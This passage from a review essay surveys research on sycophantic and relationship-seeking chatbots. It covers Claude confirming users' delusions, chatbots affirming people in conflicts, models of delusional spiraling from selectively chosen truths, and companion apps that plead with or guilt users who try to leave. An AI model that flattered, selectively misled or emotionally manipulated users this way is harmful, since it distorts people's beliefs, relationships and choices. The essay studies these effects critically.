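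These checks would cover knowledge of the right answer and the norm, but testing for knowledge of what the user values requires evidence from the user. Researchers could ask people beforehand what they want from a chatbot, record which replies they approve of at the time, and ask weeks later which replies they are glad to have received. A model would then predict both the immediate rating and the later judgment. If it predicted both well, but training on ratings still pushed its replies towards the immediate rating wherever the two differed, the fifth condition would be met for those users. Kirk and colleagues already have stated preferences and immediate ratings from the same people, but did not ask for the later judgment.

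## Do people endorse what approving chatbots do to them?

Someone who gives a chatbot's reply a thumbs-up may not know how the reply has affected them. The fourth condition for wireheading users depends on what they would think of that effect if they knew about it. Several research teams have recorded both how much people like an approving chatbot and how it changes their beliefs, decisions or relationships, but few have asked people what they think of the change.

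### Distorted beliefs and regretted messages

The largest study of ordinary use is *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), by a team led from Anthropic. It examined 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week of December 2025. To protect users' privacy, Claude models read the conversations, graded each from "none" to "severe" and summarized the patterns. On a test set, over 95% of the grades fell within one step of a human's.

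The researchers consider people disempowered if their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. A transcript seldom reveals what someone values, so the team mainly measured disempowerment potential, a conversation's risk of distorting one of these three things:

- The chatbot may distort a user's picture of reality. In a severe case, it confirms a delusion about a government plot.
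- The user may leave value judgments to the chatbot. In a severe case, they trust only its ethical guidance.
- The user may hand over actions that depend on their values. In a severe case, they let the chatbot make decisions in many areas of life.

Severe potential for reality distortion was the most common severe kind, found in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of them daily. The other two severe kinds each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. The risk was concentrated in personal matters. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

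The false beliefs usually started with the user, who brought a suspicion, asked Claude whether it was right, received emphatic agreement and built on it. In one group of conversations, Claude answered "CONFIRMED" when users took technical glitches and coincidences as proof of surveillance.

The team also looked for signs that a distortion had actually happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or expressing regret. They found distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, distorted actions in 0.018% and no distorted value judgments. These are probably underestimates, since people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never tell it.

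Most users who had adopted a false belief still held it, and some thanked Claude for opening their eyes, even though they had ended relationships or lost money because of the belief. But many users who had sent a partner, relative or former partner a message drafted by Claude regretted it at once. Some wrote "It wasn't me" or said they should have listened to their own intuition.

This regret is the study's most direct evidence that users did not endorse what had happened, because they expressed it unprompted and judged the messages by their own standards. But each summary covers only about 50 cases, and people whose messages went well had little reason to report back, so the study cannot show what share of users would regret such help.

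### Ratings of distorted conversations

Sharma and colleagues also analyzed more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. For each of the three kinds of disempowerment, interactions with moderate or severe potential received a larger share of thumbs-up than average. Ratings were also above average when the transcript showed that the user had actually adopted a false belief, but well below average when it showed distorted actions or value judgments.

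The likely explanation is that people rate how a conversation seems to them. Someone who believes Claude has helped them uncover a conspiracy thinks the help was excellent. A company that looked only at ratings would notice the messages users regretted but count the delusions as successes.

The low ratings for distorted actions partly reflect the method, however, because the classifier used regret as one of the signs of these cases. The ratings also cover whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. They may have liked the warmth or the detail and been indifferent to the part that put them at risk. People who press a rating button may differ from those who don't.

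A company's preference model could pass this bias on to a chatbot, so the team tested one that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies. They had Claude write 3,600 conversations and kept the 360 that most readily drew disempowering replies from a model instructed to give them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then produced 32 replies to each without that instruction, and the team used the preference model to pick the highest-scoring reply from sets of increasing size. Choosing from larger sets neither reduced the share of disempowering replies nor raised it much.

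This preference model was therefore less biased than the raw ratings suggest. But it did little to correct the problem, so a chatbot that already had the habit could keep it through training. The result is approximate because the prompts were artificial and the AI grader was inconsistent. The grader sometimes graded identical advice differently only because one version added a phrase such as "but you know best".

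The analysis covers only one company's chatbot, and it can't follow a person over time because it treats each conversation separately. It also can't show whether Claude caused a belief that the user may have been forming anyway; that would take an experiment.

### Conflicts with other people

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Science, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues began by measuring how readily chatbots take the user's side. Eleven models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The models affirmed the writer's action 51% of the time even on Reddit posts where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

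The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In two of them, participants imagined being the person in the wrong in a story adapted from such a post, then read a reply that either affirmed or criticized what they had done. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of their actions. The table gives the estimated effect of affirming responses compared with critical ones, in points on scales from 1 to 7.

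| | First imagined conflict experiment | Second imagined conflict experiment | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Willingness to use the source again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Belief in being in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

The first two rows show what people liked, and the last two show how the replies affected them. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had read criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read affirmation. Making the reply sound warmer or more machinelike did not change the effects on people's judgment, nor did telling them that a human had written it.

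How much these effects count as harm depends on the experiment. In the imagined conflicts, the Reddit community had judged the person to be in the wrong, so becoming surer of being right meant moving away from its verdict. The real conflicts had no such verdict, and some participants may have been right to feel justified. The experiments also had no neutral chatbot because, Cheng and colleagues explain, participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. Without one, some or all of the difference could have come from critical replies making people more apologetic.

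None of the experiments measured whether people endorsed the change in themselves. The participants' comments suggest that their approval of the affirming chatbot was poorly informed. They often called it "objective", "fair" or "honest", apparently believing its judgment was independent, when the researchers had instructed it to take the participants' side.

### Feeling understood

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 people. Ibrahim also led the study of warm chatbots, and some of the same researchers worked on both papers. The experiments included a comparison with a neutral chatbot that presented several perspectives. A second pass through the language model removed any remaining validation from its replies.

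They report most results as an effect size, d, the difference between two groups' averages measured in standard deviations. If d is 0.2, a random member of the higher-scoring group outscores a random member of the other about 56% of the time. If d is 0.7, this happens about 69% of the time.

In the first study, people said they valued emotional support and reassurance about their strengths far more from someone close to them than from an AI. In the second, other participants discussed a personal problem with one of the chatbots. Those who used the sycophantic one felt they got more emotional support (d = 0.54) and more reassurance (d = 0.73) than those who used the neutral one, but its practical help was no better. The sycophantic chatbot thus gave people what they mostly looked for in friends and family. They may well have welcomed this, since people can value comfort from an AI less without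 objecting to it.

In the main three-week experiment, 1,364 participants either were assigned no chatbot or had twelve conversations with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging one. They discussed possibly unwise things they were considering, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. People in the sycophantic group felt more understood than those in the neutral group, found the conversations more helpful and felt better afterwards.

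These good feelings did not carry over into the rest of their lives. People who used the sycophantic chatbot did not feel more understood by other people, and their emotional well-being was no different from that of the other chatbot groups. They were less satisfied with their social interactions than the neutral group (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale, d = 0.20), although they spent as much time with others. They also became almost as inclined to seek advice from the chatbot as from friends and family. The researchers had planned to measure social satisfaction but treated it as exploratory, so that finding needs to be replicated.

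In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that one conversation with the sycophantic chatbot did not make people blame the other party in a conflict more than one with the neutral chatbot did, nor did it make them worse at taking that person's perspective. This doesn't contradict Cheng's results, because blaming the other party is different from feeling in the right. But it gives more reason to suspect that part of the large effect in Cheng's experiments came from the critical replies.

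The final study let 500 people try all three chatbots, unlabeled and in random order, and choose which one to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot was the choice of 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. Their choice is closer to a measure of endorsement than a rating is, because they had tried the alternatives. But they had exchanged only three messages with each chatbot, and nobody had told them how the sycophantic one might affect their satisfaction with other people.

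### When people like flattery and it does little harm

An approving chatbot may please people without changing them much. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: one told to put accuracy before agreement, one with its ordinary behavior, one told to be mildly sycophantic, and one told to be strongly sycophantic. The four did about equally well on a test of general knowledge. But when a simulated user repeatedly pushed a wrong answer, the version told to put accuracy first ended with 82% of its answers right, compared with 60% for the ordinary version and 9% for the strongly sycophantic one.

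People liked the accurate version least. In the first of two studies, 200 participants discussed questions such as whether a four-day working week should be standard. On five-point scales, they rated the accurate version 3.66 for respect and the strongly sycophantic one 4.47. For satisfaction, they rated the accurate version 3.76 and the ordinary one 4.41. The three versions other than the accurate one did not differ significantly from each other on these measures.

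The effects on users were much less clear. Participants changed their stated opinion in about 37% of discussions, with no detectable difference between versions. They lost confidence in 14% of discussions with the accurate version and 4% of those with the ordinary one, but the evidence for a general effect was borderline. In the second study, 198 other people wrote emails and revised them with a chatbot's feedback. Their final emails were about equally good whichever version they used.

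Naveed and Fain stress that people did not knowingly choose wrong answers, since accuracy and approval were measured on different tasks. Their instructions changed both the chatbots' tone and their willingness to agree, so participants may have disliked the accurate version's tone more than its independence. They cite an international survey in which people named truthfulness more often than anything else they wanted from AI, which is compatible with disliking how a chatbot delivers the truth.

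*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against the view that sycophancy generally distorts people's choices. Its 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning. Then they either decided alone, talked with an ordinary chatbot, or talked with one told to be more sycophantic.

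The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it. Yet people who talked with it ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than people who decided alone. They were also slightly more accurate in tasks with a right answer. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that even a one-sided adviser brings up considerations people had missed. They asked 249 researchers for predictions, and 82% expected the chatbot to drive people further apart. The more sycophantic version reduced the benefit but still did not push people significantly further apart than deciding alone.

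These decisions were less personal than a quarrel with a partner, and the people making them had no grievance or delusion to protect. Moving away from an initial leaning is also not necessarily an improvement when the choice is subjective. Still, the experiment shows that a chatbot can flatter people and leave them better informed than they would have been without it. Cheng's experiments could not test this because every participant received advice.

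Participants also found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. This fits the other two studies. Ibrahim and colleagues found that people preferred a chatbot that validated them to one stripped of validation, and Naveed and Fain found that adding more validation to an ordinary chatbot did not raise its ratings. People seem to like roughly the amount of agreement that current chatbots already give, so users' approval alone may not push companies towards ever cruder flattery. But all three teams produced the extra flattery by instructing a model, and training on millions of ratings could produce subtler kinds that people like more.

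### How selected truths can mislead a rational person

A chatbot can lead people into false beliefs even if they have no weakness for flattery. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, by Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths, describes how. Suppose a user tells a chatbot their theory, and the chatbot responds with examples that the theory would predict. If the user takes these as independent evidence, each one makes them more confident. But the examples came from the theory rather than from the world, so the user is no closer to the truth.

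Batista and Griffiths tested this with 557 people and a number puzzle. Participants saw the sequence 2-4-6 and had to guess the rule behind it, which was that all three numbers are even. Most first guesses in puzzles of this kind are too narrow, such as "numbers that go up by two". In each later round, participants gave GPT-5.1 their guess and it showed them another sequence. Only 5.9% of people found the rule when GPT-5.1 chose sequences in its ordinary way, compared with 29.5% when it showed random sequences of even numbers. The ordinary chatbot also raised people's confidence about as much as one told to confirm their guesses.

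This result seems to conflict with Conlon and Schwardmann's, in which an ordinary chatbot made people more accurate. But in the puzzle, the chatbot was the only source of new evidence and chose that evidence after receiving the person's guess. It could not make up for the bias by supplying facts people had overlooked.

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, extended the idea to long conversations. They modeled an ideal reasoner, a user who updates her beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. In their example, she wants to know whether vaccines are safe. They are, but she starts out undecided, at 50%. Each round of conversation has four steps:

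1. She states an opinion, choosing it at random in proportion to her current belief. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are safe, she says so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot receives two new facts. Each has a 60% chance of pointing towards safety and a 40% chance of pointing towards danger.
3. The chatbot tells her one of them. An impartial chatbot picks at random, and a sycophantic one picks the fact that best supports what she has just said.
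4. She updates her belief on the assumption that the chatbot picked at random.

Each fact she hears multiplies or divides her odds by 1.5. Suppose the chatbot flatters her in every round but never lies. When she says she doubts vaccines, it can mention a danger unless both facts point to safety, so she hears about a danger 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²). When she says she trusts them, she hears about a danger only if both facts point to danger, which happens 16% of the time (0.4²).

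While she is undecided, these figures average 40%, the same as with an impartial chatbot, and she tends to drift towards the truth. But once she is more than about 71% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she hears about dangers more than half the time. She reaches this point after hearing only three more alarming facts than reassuring ones. Each alarming fact then makes her more likely to voice doubt again, which brings more of them. With these numbers, about 15% of such users would eventually become 99% certain that vaccines are dangerous without ever hearing a false statement, compared with under 1% of those who talk to an impartial chatbot.

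Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy. Delusions became significantly more common even when the chatbot was truthful and flattered the user in only 10% of rounds. When the chatbot could make up facts and flattered the user in every round, half of the simulated users became certain of a falsehood. Preventing a chatbot from stating falsehoods therefore reduces the danger but does not remove it.

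The model covers belief but not pleasure, so it does not describe wireheading by itself. Its user also gets information only from the chatbot, whereas real people read other things and have friends who disagree with them. Allan Brooks, for instance, could ask a second chatbot about his supposed formula. However, real people may reason less well than the model's ideal user.

### What knowing about flattery changes

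If people were misled only because they trusted the chatbot too much, a warning should protect them. Chandra and colleagues tested this by modeling a user who knows exactly how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies. She doesn't know how often this chatbot flatters, but she can estimate it from what it tells her.

She became deluded much less often, but a chatbot that could lie still misled her more often than an impartial one when it flattered her in 10% to 50% of rounds. Above 50%, the flattery became obvious and she discounted what the chatbot said. A chatbot that only selected truths misled her more than one that lied, probably because selection is harder to detect. A user who knows that a chatbot leaves facts out still doesn't know which ones.

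Real users have had similar trouble. Brooks and Eugene Torres, an accountant who believed he was trapped in a false universe, both came to suspect that ChatGPT was flattering them. According to Chandra and colleagues, both remained deluded for some time afterwards.

In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested warnings on 2,610 people. Each participant talked to a chatbot about a real conflict, and the chatbot took their side. Some saw a banner throughout the conversation saying that the chatbot was AI, but this banner had no detectable effect. Others saw a banner that also said the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. For some of these people, the banner added that such agreement could harm relationships and well-being.

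The stronger warnings slightly lowered people's trust in the chatbot and their wish to use it again, with effect sizes between 0.11 and 0.18. They did not reliably make people feel less in the right or more willing to repair the relationship. The experiment can't rule out a small benefit, because the margin of error for feeling in the right extends to about 0.2, and the researchers had decided beforehand that an effect of 0.15 would matter. At best, the warnings removed a small part of the chatbot's influence.

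One possible reason is that the warnings did not reduce how understood and cared for people felt, and this feeling may be what persuades them. Another is that people can easily assume a general warning is meant for others. More specific information may work better. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tested an interface that exposes the manipulative tactics of an AI agent with a hidden incentive, and the interface significantly reduced how far the agent shifted people's beliefs. But the two experiments also differ in what the AI does, and people may find it easier to resist an agent that steers them towards its own goal than one that confirms what they already believe.

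### Is it paternalism to call this unendorsed?

People who know that a chatbot is flattering them sometimes want it to continue. In one Reddit discussion, a user worried about an article on a woman who found ChatGPT helpful during her divorce even though it only flattered her. Another replied that this seemed to be exactly what she needed, and that outsiders did not know her inner experience. If that is right, researchers who say she does not endorse the result are substituting their own idea of a good life for hers.

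Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected this exchange along with about 3,600 posts and 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, all from the second half of 2025. Many users had worked out that ChatGPT was flattering them. Some gave it deliberately bad business ideas to see if it would object, and others put the same question to a different chatbot or reworded it with a different slant.

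By a rough keyword count, about 10% of the discussions expressed positive feelings about sycophancy or related behavior, and about 9% raised serious concerns. Some of the people who valued it were dealing with trauma, isolation or low self-esteem. One mental health practitioner defended GPT-4o for praising people's courage in seeking support. A few people compared such behavior to the unconditional acceptance that the psychologist Carl Rogers recommended to therapists.

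Others did not endorse the flattery, and many went to some trouble to avoid it. About 8% of the discussions concerned custom instructions or prompts to reduce it, such as telling ChatGPT to challenge faulty reasoning. Some users switched to another chatbot or stopped discussing personal matters with AI. One had been confident in a project because of ChatGPT's praise and lost all motivation to continue after realizing that the praise meant nothing.

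People who post about sycophancy are not typical users, and keyword counts can misrepresent their views. Still, the posts show that some people would want flattery even if they recognized it. Enjoying validation is also not in itself a mistake, since Bhattacharjee and colleagues found in data from human raters that the preference for agreement is often strongest where the user is right.

Sharma and colleagues accept much of the objection. They write that adults sometimes choose to give authority to others, and that the high ratings could reflect a lasting human desire to defer. They also say that people must discover their own values, so an AI that imposes good values on a user could disempower them too. But their measure cannot distinguish someone who has thought carefully and decided to let Claude plan their week from someone who has lost confidence in their own judgment.

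The objection is convincing when people know they are receiving comfort, but much weaker when they believe they are receiving an honest opinion. Cheng's participants thought the chatbot was objective, and those who considered it more objective were more strongly affected by it. Approval that depends on this mistake is not endorsement, because endorsement requires a person to be informed. Pointing this out is not paternalistic, because it applies the user's own standard: a person who asks "was I wrong?" presumably wants to know.

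A user convinced of a conspiracy will approve of the chatbot that confirmed it, but only for as long as the belief lasts. Such a user can't knowingly endorse being deceived, because recognizing the deception would end it. Critics could abuse this reasoning to dismiss anyone who disagrees with them as deluded, so it needs a check that doesn't depend on the critics' opinions, such as what people said they wanted beforehand or what they say after learning the facts. Brooks's later rejection of what ChatGPT had told him is good evidence that he did not endorse being deceived.

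A user's endorsement also does not settle whether a chatbot did harm. If it talks someone out of apologizing to a friend, the friend loses something too, even if the user is content. That would be a reason to object to the chatbot, but it would not mean the chatbot had wireheaded the user.

The studies differ in how much they can contribute to this question.

| Study | Effect on the user | Evidence about endorsement |
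|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | Signs of false beliefs and unsuitable actions | Unprompted regret from some users |
| Cheng and colleagues | Surer of being right, less willing to repair | None |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, three-week trial and choice test | Lower satisfaction with other people | A choice between unlabeled chatbots, without knowledge of their effects |
| Naveed and Fain | Little detectable harm | None |
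| Conlon and Schwardmann | Less extreme choices, slightly better accuracy | Willingness to use the same chatbot again |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, warning labels | No reliable protection from warnings | Less wish to return after a warning |
| Noshin and colleagues | Only users' own accounts | Views of people who had noticed the flattery |

Only the first and last of these include people judging the chatbot's influence on them after recognizing it, and in both cases those people were self-selected, since they chose to speak up. The warning-label experiment came close to doing better. At the end, the researchers told all participants that the chatbot had been instructed to take their side, but they had already collected their measures, so they did not learn whether people who had just enjoyed the conversation were still glad to have had it. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* did question people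 after revealing the agent's incentive, but it asked about their trust. Their trust in AI in general had fallen by then, even among those who had not seen the agent's tactics exposed during the conversation.

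## Does attachment to a chatbot leave people better off?

A chatbot can flatter someone into a mistake in one conversation, but attachment builds over weeks, so researchers have to follow people for that long to learn whether it does them any good. The result closest to wireheading would be that people want the chatbot more while they enjoy it less, or while their lives get no better. Their condition would be closer to that of the rat at the lever than to Bostrom's bliss loop, because wanting can grow without any extra pleasure.

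### Relief from loneliness

Companion chatbots comfort people, at least for a while. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, describes experiments in which talking to a companion temporarily relieved loneliness, including over a week of use, because people felt heard. It helped more than watching YouTube, keeping a journal or talking to an AI assistant built for tasks, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) compared three five-minute conversations with an ordinary chatbot to journaling on the same topics, and found that the conversations improved people's mood in the moment.

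In another trial in the review, people texted every day with either a chatbot or a randomly chosen human peer, and texting with the peer reduced loneliness more. But the human partners had first met briefly in person, and the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations. The trial may therefore understate how much a well-made companion chatbot can help.

People with few others to talk to may benefit most from a companion chatbot, but they may also be at the greatest risk of harm. Their alternative may be nobody at all, so a chatbot that helps less than a human peer could still be worth having. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) summarizes research in which isolated people found chatbot companions highly useful. It also cites evidence that heavy, emotionally dependent use can displace human contact and worsen loneliness, particularly in people who already lack support.

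An app designed for well-being may avoid some of this risk. The review reports that college students who used a wellness companion for six weeks improved in emotional and general well-being compared with students without it. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) tested one such app, Flourish, in a six-week randomized trial. Its chatbot holds brief conversations and recommends coping strategies drawn from research. Flourish also uses methods of engagement optimization, rewarding use with badges and streaks.

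### Four weeks with ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the first long trials, which OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran together. The researchers asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice with personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning compulsive use with bad consequences.

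On average, people ended the month slightly less lonely but socialized slightly less. Neither change can be attributed to ChatGPT, because every group used it and the holidays or the season could have had the same effect.

People spent the most time with the engaging voice, at 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text. Among people who spent equal time with the chatbot, those with either voice were a little less lonely and less dependent than those with text. The differences in loneliness were tiny (coefficients of 0.03 and 0.04 on a scale from 1 to 4) and disappeared at high levels of use. So a more engaging chatbot did not make the average person more dependent within a month.

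People who used ChatGPT more each day ended up lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk, so some may have used the chatbot more because their month was going badly. The researchers also didn't track whether people's enjoyment changed, so we can't tell from the trial whether their desire to use the chatbot diverged from their enjoyment of it.

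*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes the same trial alongside OpenAI's own data. The researchers ran automatic classifiers over more than 3 million conversations and received 4,076 survey replies. Most people used ChatGPT in a neutral or practical way, and a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations, so averages can hide serious effects on a few people. The heaviest users of its voice mode were slightly more likely than others to consider ChatGPT a friend and to be upset by changes in its voice or personality, but only a minority of them held such views.

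### A chatbot that seeks a relationship

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test of wanting and liking. The researchers found a direction in the internal activity of Llama 3.1 70B that made the model seek a relationship with the user, for example by expressing emotion, claiming to have had personal experiences or confiding in the user. They pushed the model along this direction or against it to make five versions, from cold and formal to very warm.

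They randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to these versions for four weeks, with a five-to-ten-minute conversation every weekday. Some people discussed emotional and personal matters, and others discussed British politics. A separate group of 1,506 had only one conversation.

At first, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth conversation, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people tired of the warm versions and grew to like the others more. They never rated the warm versions as more helpful. A company that trains a model on reactions to single conversations would therefore overestimate how much people will like the model's warmth a month later.

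Attachment moved the other way. Each week the team asked how sad people felt when conversations ended. This separation distress was 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions and rose over the month, while people's sense that the AI understood them declined. People who had talked to these versions also became more interested in future AI companionship, by about 6 points relative to the others. At the end, 44% of all participants chose to say goodbye to their chatbot.

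Kirk and colleagues classed 23% of participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less, but wanting and liking mostly moved together. About 68% of participants came to want the AI more and 41% came to like it less, so if the two changes had been unrelated, 28% would have shown both, rather than 23%.

The comparison between randomly assigned groups is better evidence. For every 23 people given a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one additional person showed the split between wanting and liking. When the conversations were also emotional, as they usually are with a companion, it was one additional person in every 11.

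Sadness at losing the chatbot is an imperfect measure of wanting it, and most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when the loss was near. The study schedule fixed how often people talked to the chatbot, so they couldn't show a growing urge by using it more. Still, their greater interest in future companionship also suggests that they came to want the chatbot more.

A month of use produced no clear benefit to offset this. Relationship-seeking versions improved people's mood right after a conversation by about 2.5 points, but this boost faded over the weeks. Compared with the relationship-avoiding versions, they had no detectable effect on emotional health (margin of error ±0.05 standard deviations) or on loneliness and social connection. People who discussed emotional matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics (0.06 standard deviations).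 But they were no worse off than people who had only one conversation, so they may have missed a benefit rather than been harmed.

This is the closest any of these trials comes to wireheading, though in a mild form. People still liked the warm versions slightly better at the end, and their health did not suffer. The effects were strongest at a moderate setting of 0.5, where 1 was the warmest. By the team's measure, the median model released in 2025 would score about 0.28, and models had been getting more relationship-seeking each year.

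### One piece of advice, and two weeks without AI

Even a single conversation can influence what people do without making them better off. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 UK adults talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Some discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 76% of those who had sought personal advice said they had followed it, compared with 60% of the control group, whose chatbot had also offered suggestions.

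Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than those who had discussed hobbies, but the difference was gone by the follow-up. People may feel low after talking about a problem even when the talk is worthwhile. The trial did not measure attachment, and one conversation could hardly produce much, so it provides no evidence on whether people came to want the chatbot more. It does show that people's readiness to act on a chatbot's advice is a poor guide to whether the advice helps them.

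A newer trial took AI away from people who already used it. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one. A browser extension blocked the websites. The longer break reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations relative to the shorter one, and participants met more people in person. Their mood and general well-being did not change detectably.

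Attachment doesn't seem to explain this result. Most participants (84%) used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and a fifth had never used AI socially. During the break, some asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues instead. An assistant can thus reduce people's contact with others just by being convenient. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) similarly found that sustained use for companionship predicted lower well-being through less human interaction.

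Two weeks after the longer break ended, participants were still less lonely than those who had taken the shorter one. They also said they were using AI less, but the usage records that some of them shared showed no significant difference between the groups. A clear drop in use would have been good evidence of what people endorse after trying life without AI. Everyone in the trial had agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably kept out the people most attached to it. The effect on loneliness is small, and participants knew which group they were in, so their expectations may account for part of it.

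### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

Companies can also prolong contact on purpose. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School, who had earlier found that AI companions relieve loneliness, went on to study what companion apps do when a user tries to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) first reports that users said goodbye in 12 to 23% of conversations in three datasets, and in more than half of the longest ones. A goodbye therefore gives an app a clear signal that the user is about to leave.

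The researchers then had GPT-4o play a user in 200 conversations on each of six popular apps. After four exchanges it said goodbye, and two of the researchers judged whether the app's reply was manipulative. The share of manipulative replies was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai, 13.5% on Chai and zero on Flourish. The paper's main figure of 37% is the average without Flourish. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Others included pleading, demanding an answer and pretending to hold the user back.

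The audit cannot show where this behavior came from. Companies may have designed it, or training may have produced it. The chatbots may also have been playing clingy characters, since the researchers talked to popular fictional characters on three of the apps. Chai had the lowest rate of the five, although Chai Research had earlier selected its chatbots' replies to make conversations longer, so optimizing for conversation length evidently doesn't have to produce many manipulative goodbyes.

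To measure the effect on people, the team had 1,161 adults chat with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. It answered with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies modeled on the audit, and people could leave or keep talking for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read such an exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

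| Reply to the goodbye | Average time stayed | Messages sent | Would stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hints at one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complains of getting no answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Pleads not to be left | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

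Time spent rose about sixfold at most; the abstract's claim of up to 14 times more engagement refers to a different measure. The extra time was also modest, at about a minute, and participants instructed to say goodbye may be easier to detain than people who have decided to leave.

The chatbot's hint at something unsaid kept people in the conversation by making them curious, while other replies made them angry enough to write back, so enjoyment did not explain why they stayed. In a sample of conversations that continued, three-quarters of users repeated that they wanted to go, and many stayed polite. In a second experiment with 1,160 people, the hint again kept people longer but did not make them expect to enjoy staying more, whether they had chatted for five minutes or fifteen.

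These replies increase engagement against the user's stated wish, which is strong evidence that the user does not endorse the extra time. But that time is not especially pleasant, so the tactic does not meet the third condition for wireheading users. It is more like a salesperson blocking the door. The market may not correct the tactic, because the most effective reply did not make people more inclined to quit.

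### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

Users often describe their attachment as a real relationship. Studies summarized in *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) document friendship, growing intimacy and a sense of support, along with psychological dependence in some users. Some people said they had rehearsed social situations with a companion, which could help them with other people.

Many such attachments became public in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. Lai (2026) recounts in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* that one student told Sam Altman the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Lai analyzed 1,482 posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o. In about 27% of them, the writer expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and in 13% the writer reported depending on it for work or other tasks. One writer called GPT-4o a "safe haven". *The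 GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who cried all morning and another user who said the model's warmth had changed their daily life.

The posts came from only 381 accounts, all using a protest slogan, so they don't show how common such feelings were. OpenAI restored the model for paying users within days. OpenAI (2026) later announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good in February 2026, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. On a service with hundreds of millions of users, that could still be hundreds of thousands of people. Small (2026) reported in *OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model* that more than 21,000 people signed a petition to save the model, and that one woman told the BBC she had cried over the "death" of her AI husband. Others tried to build their own versions, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some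 ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*.

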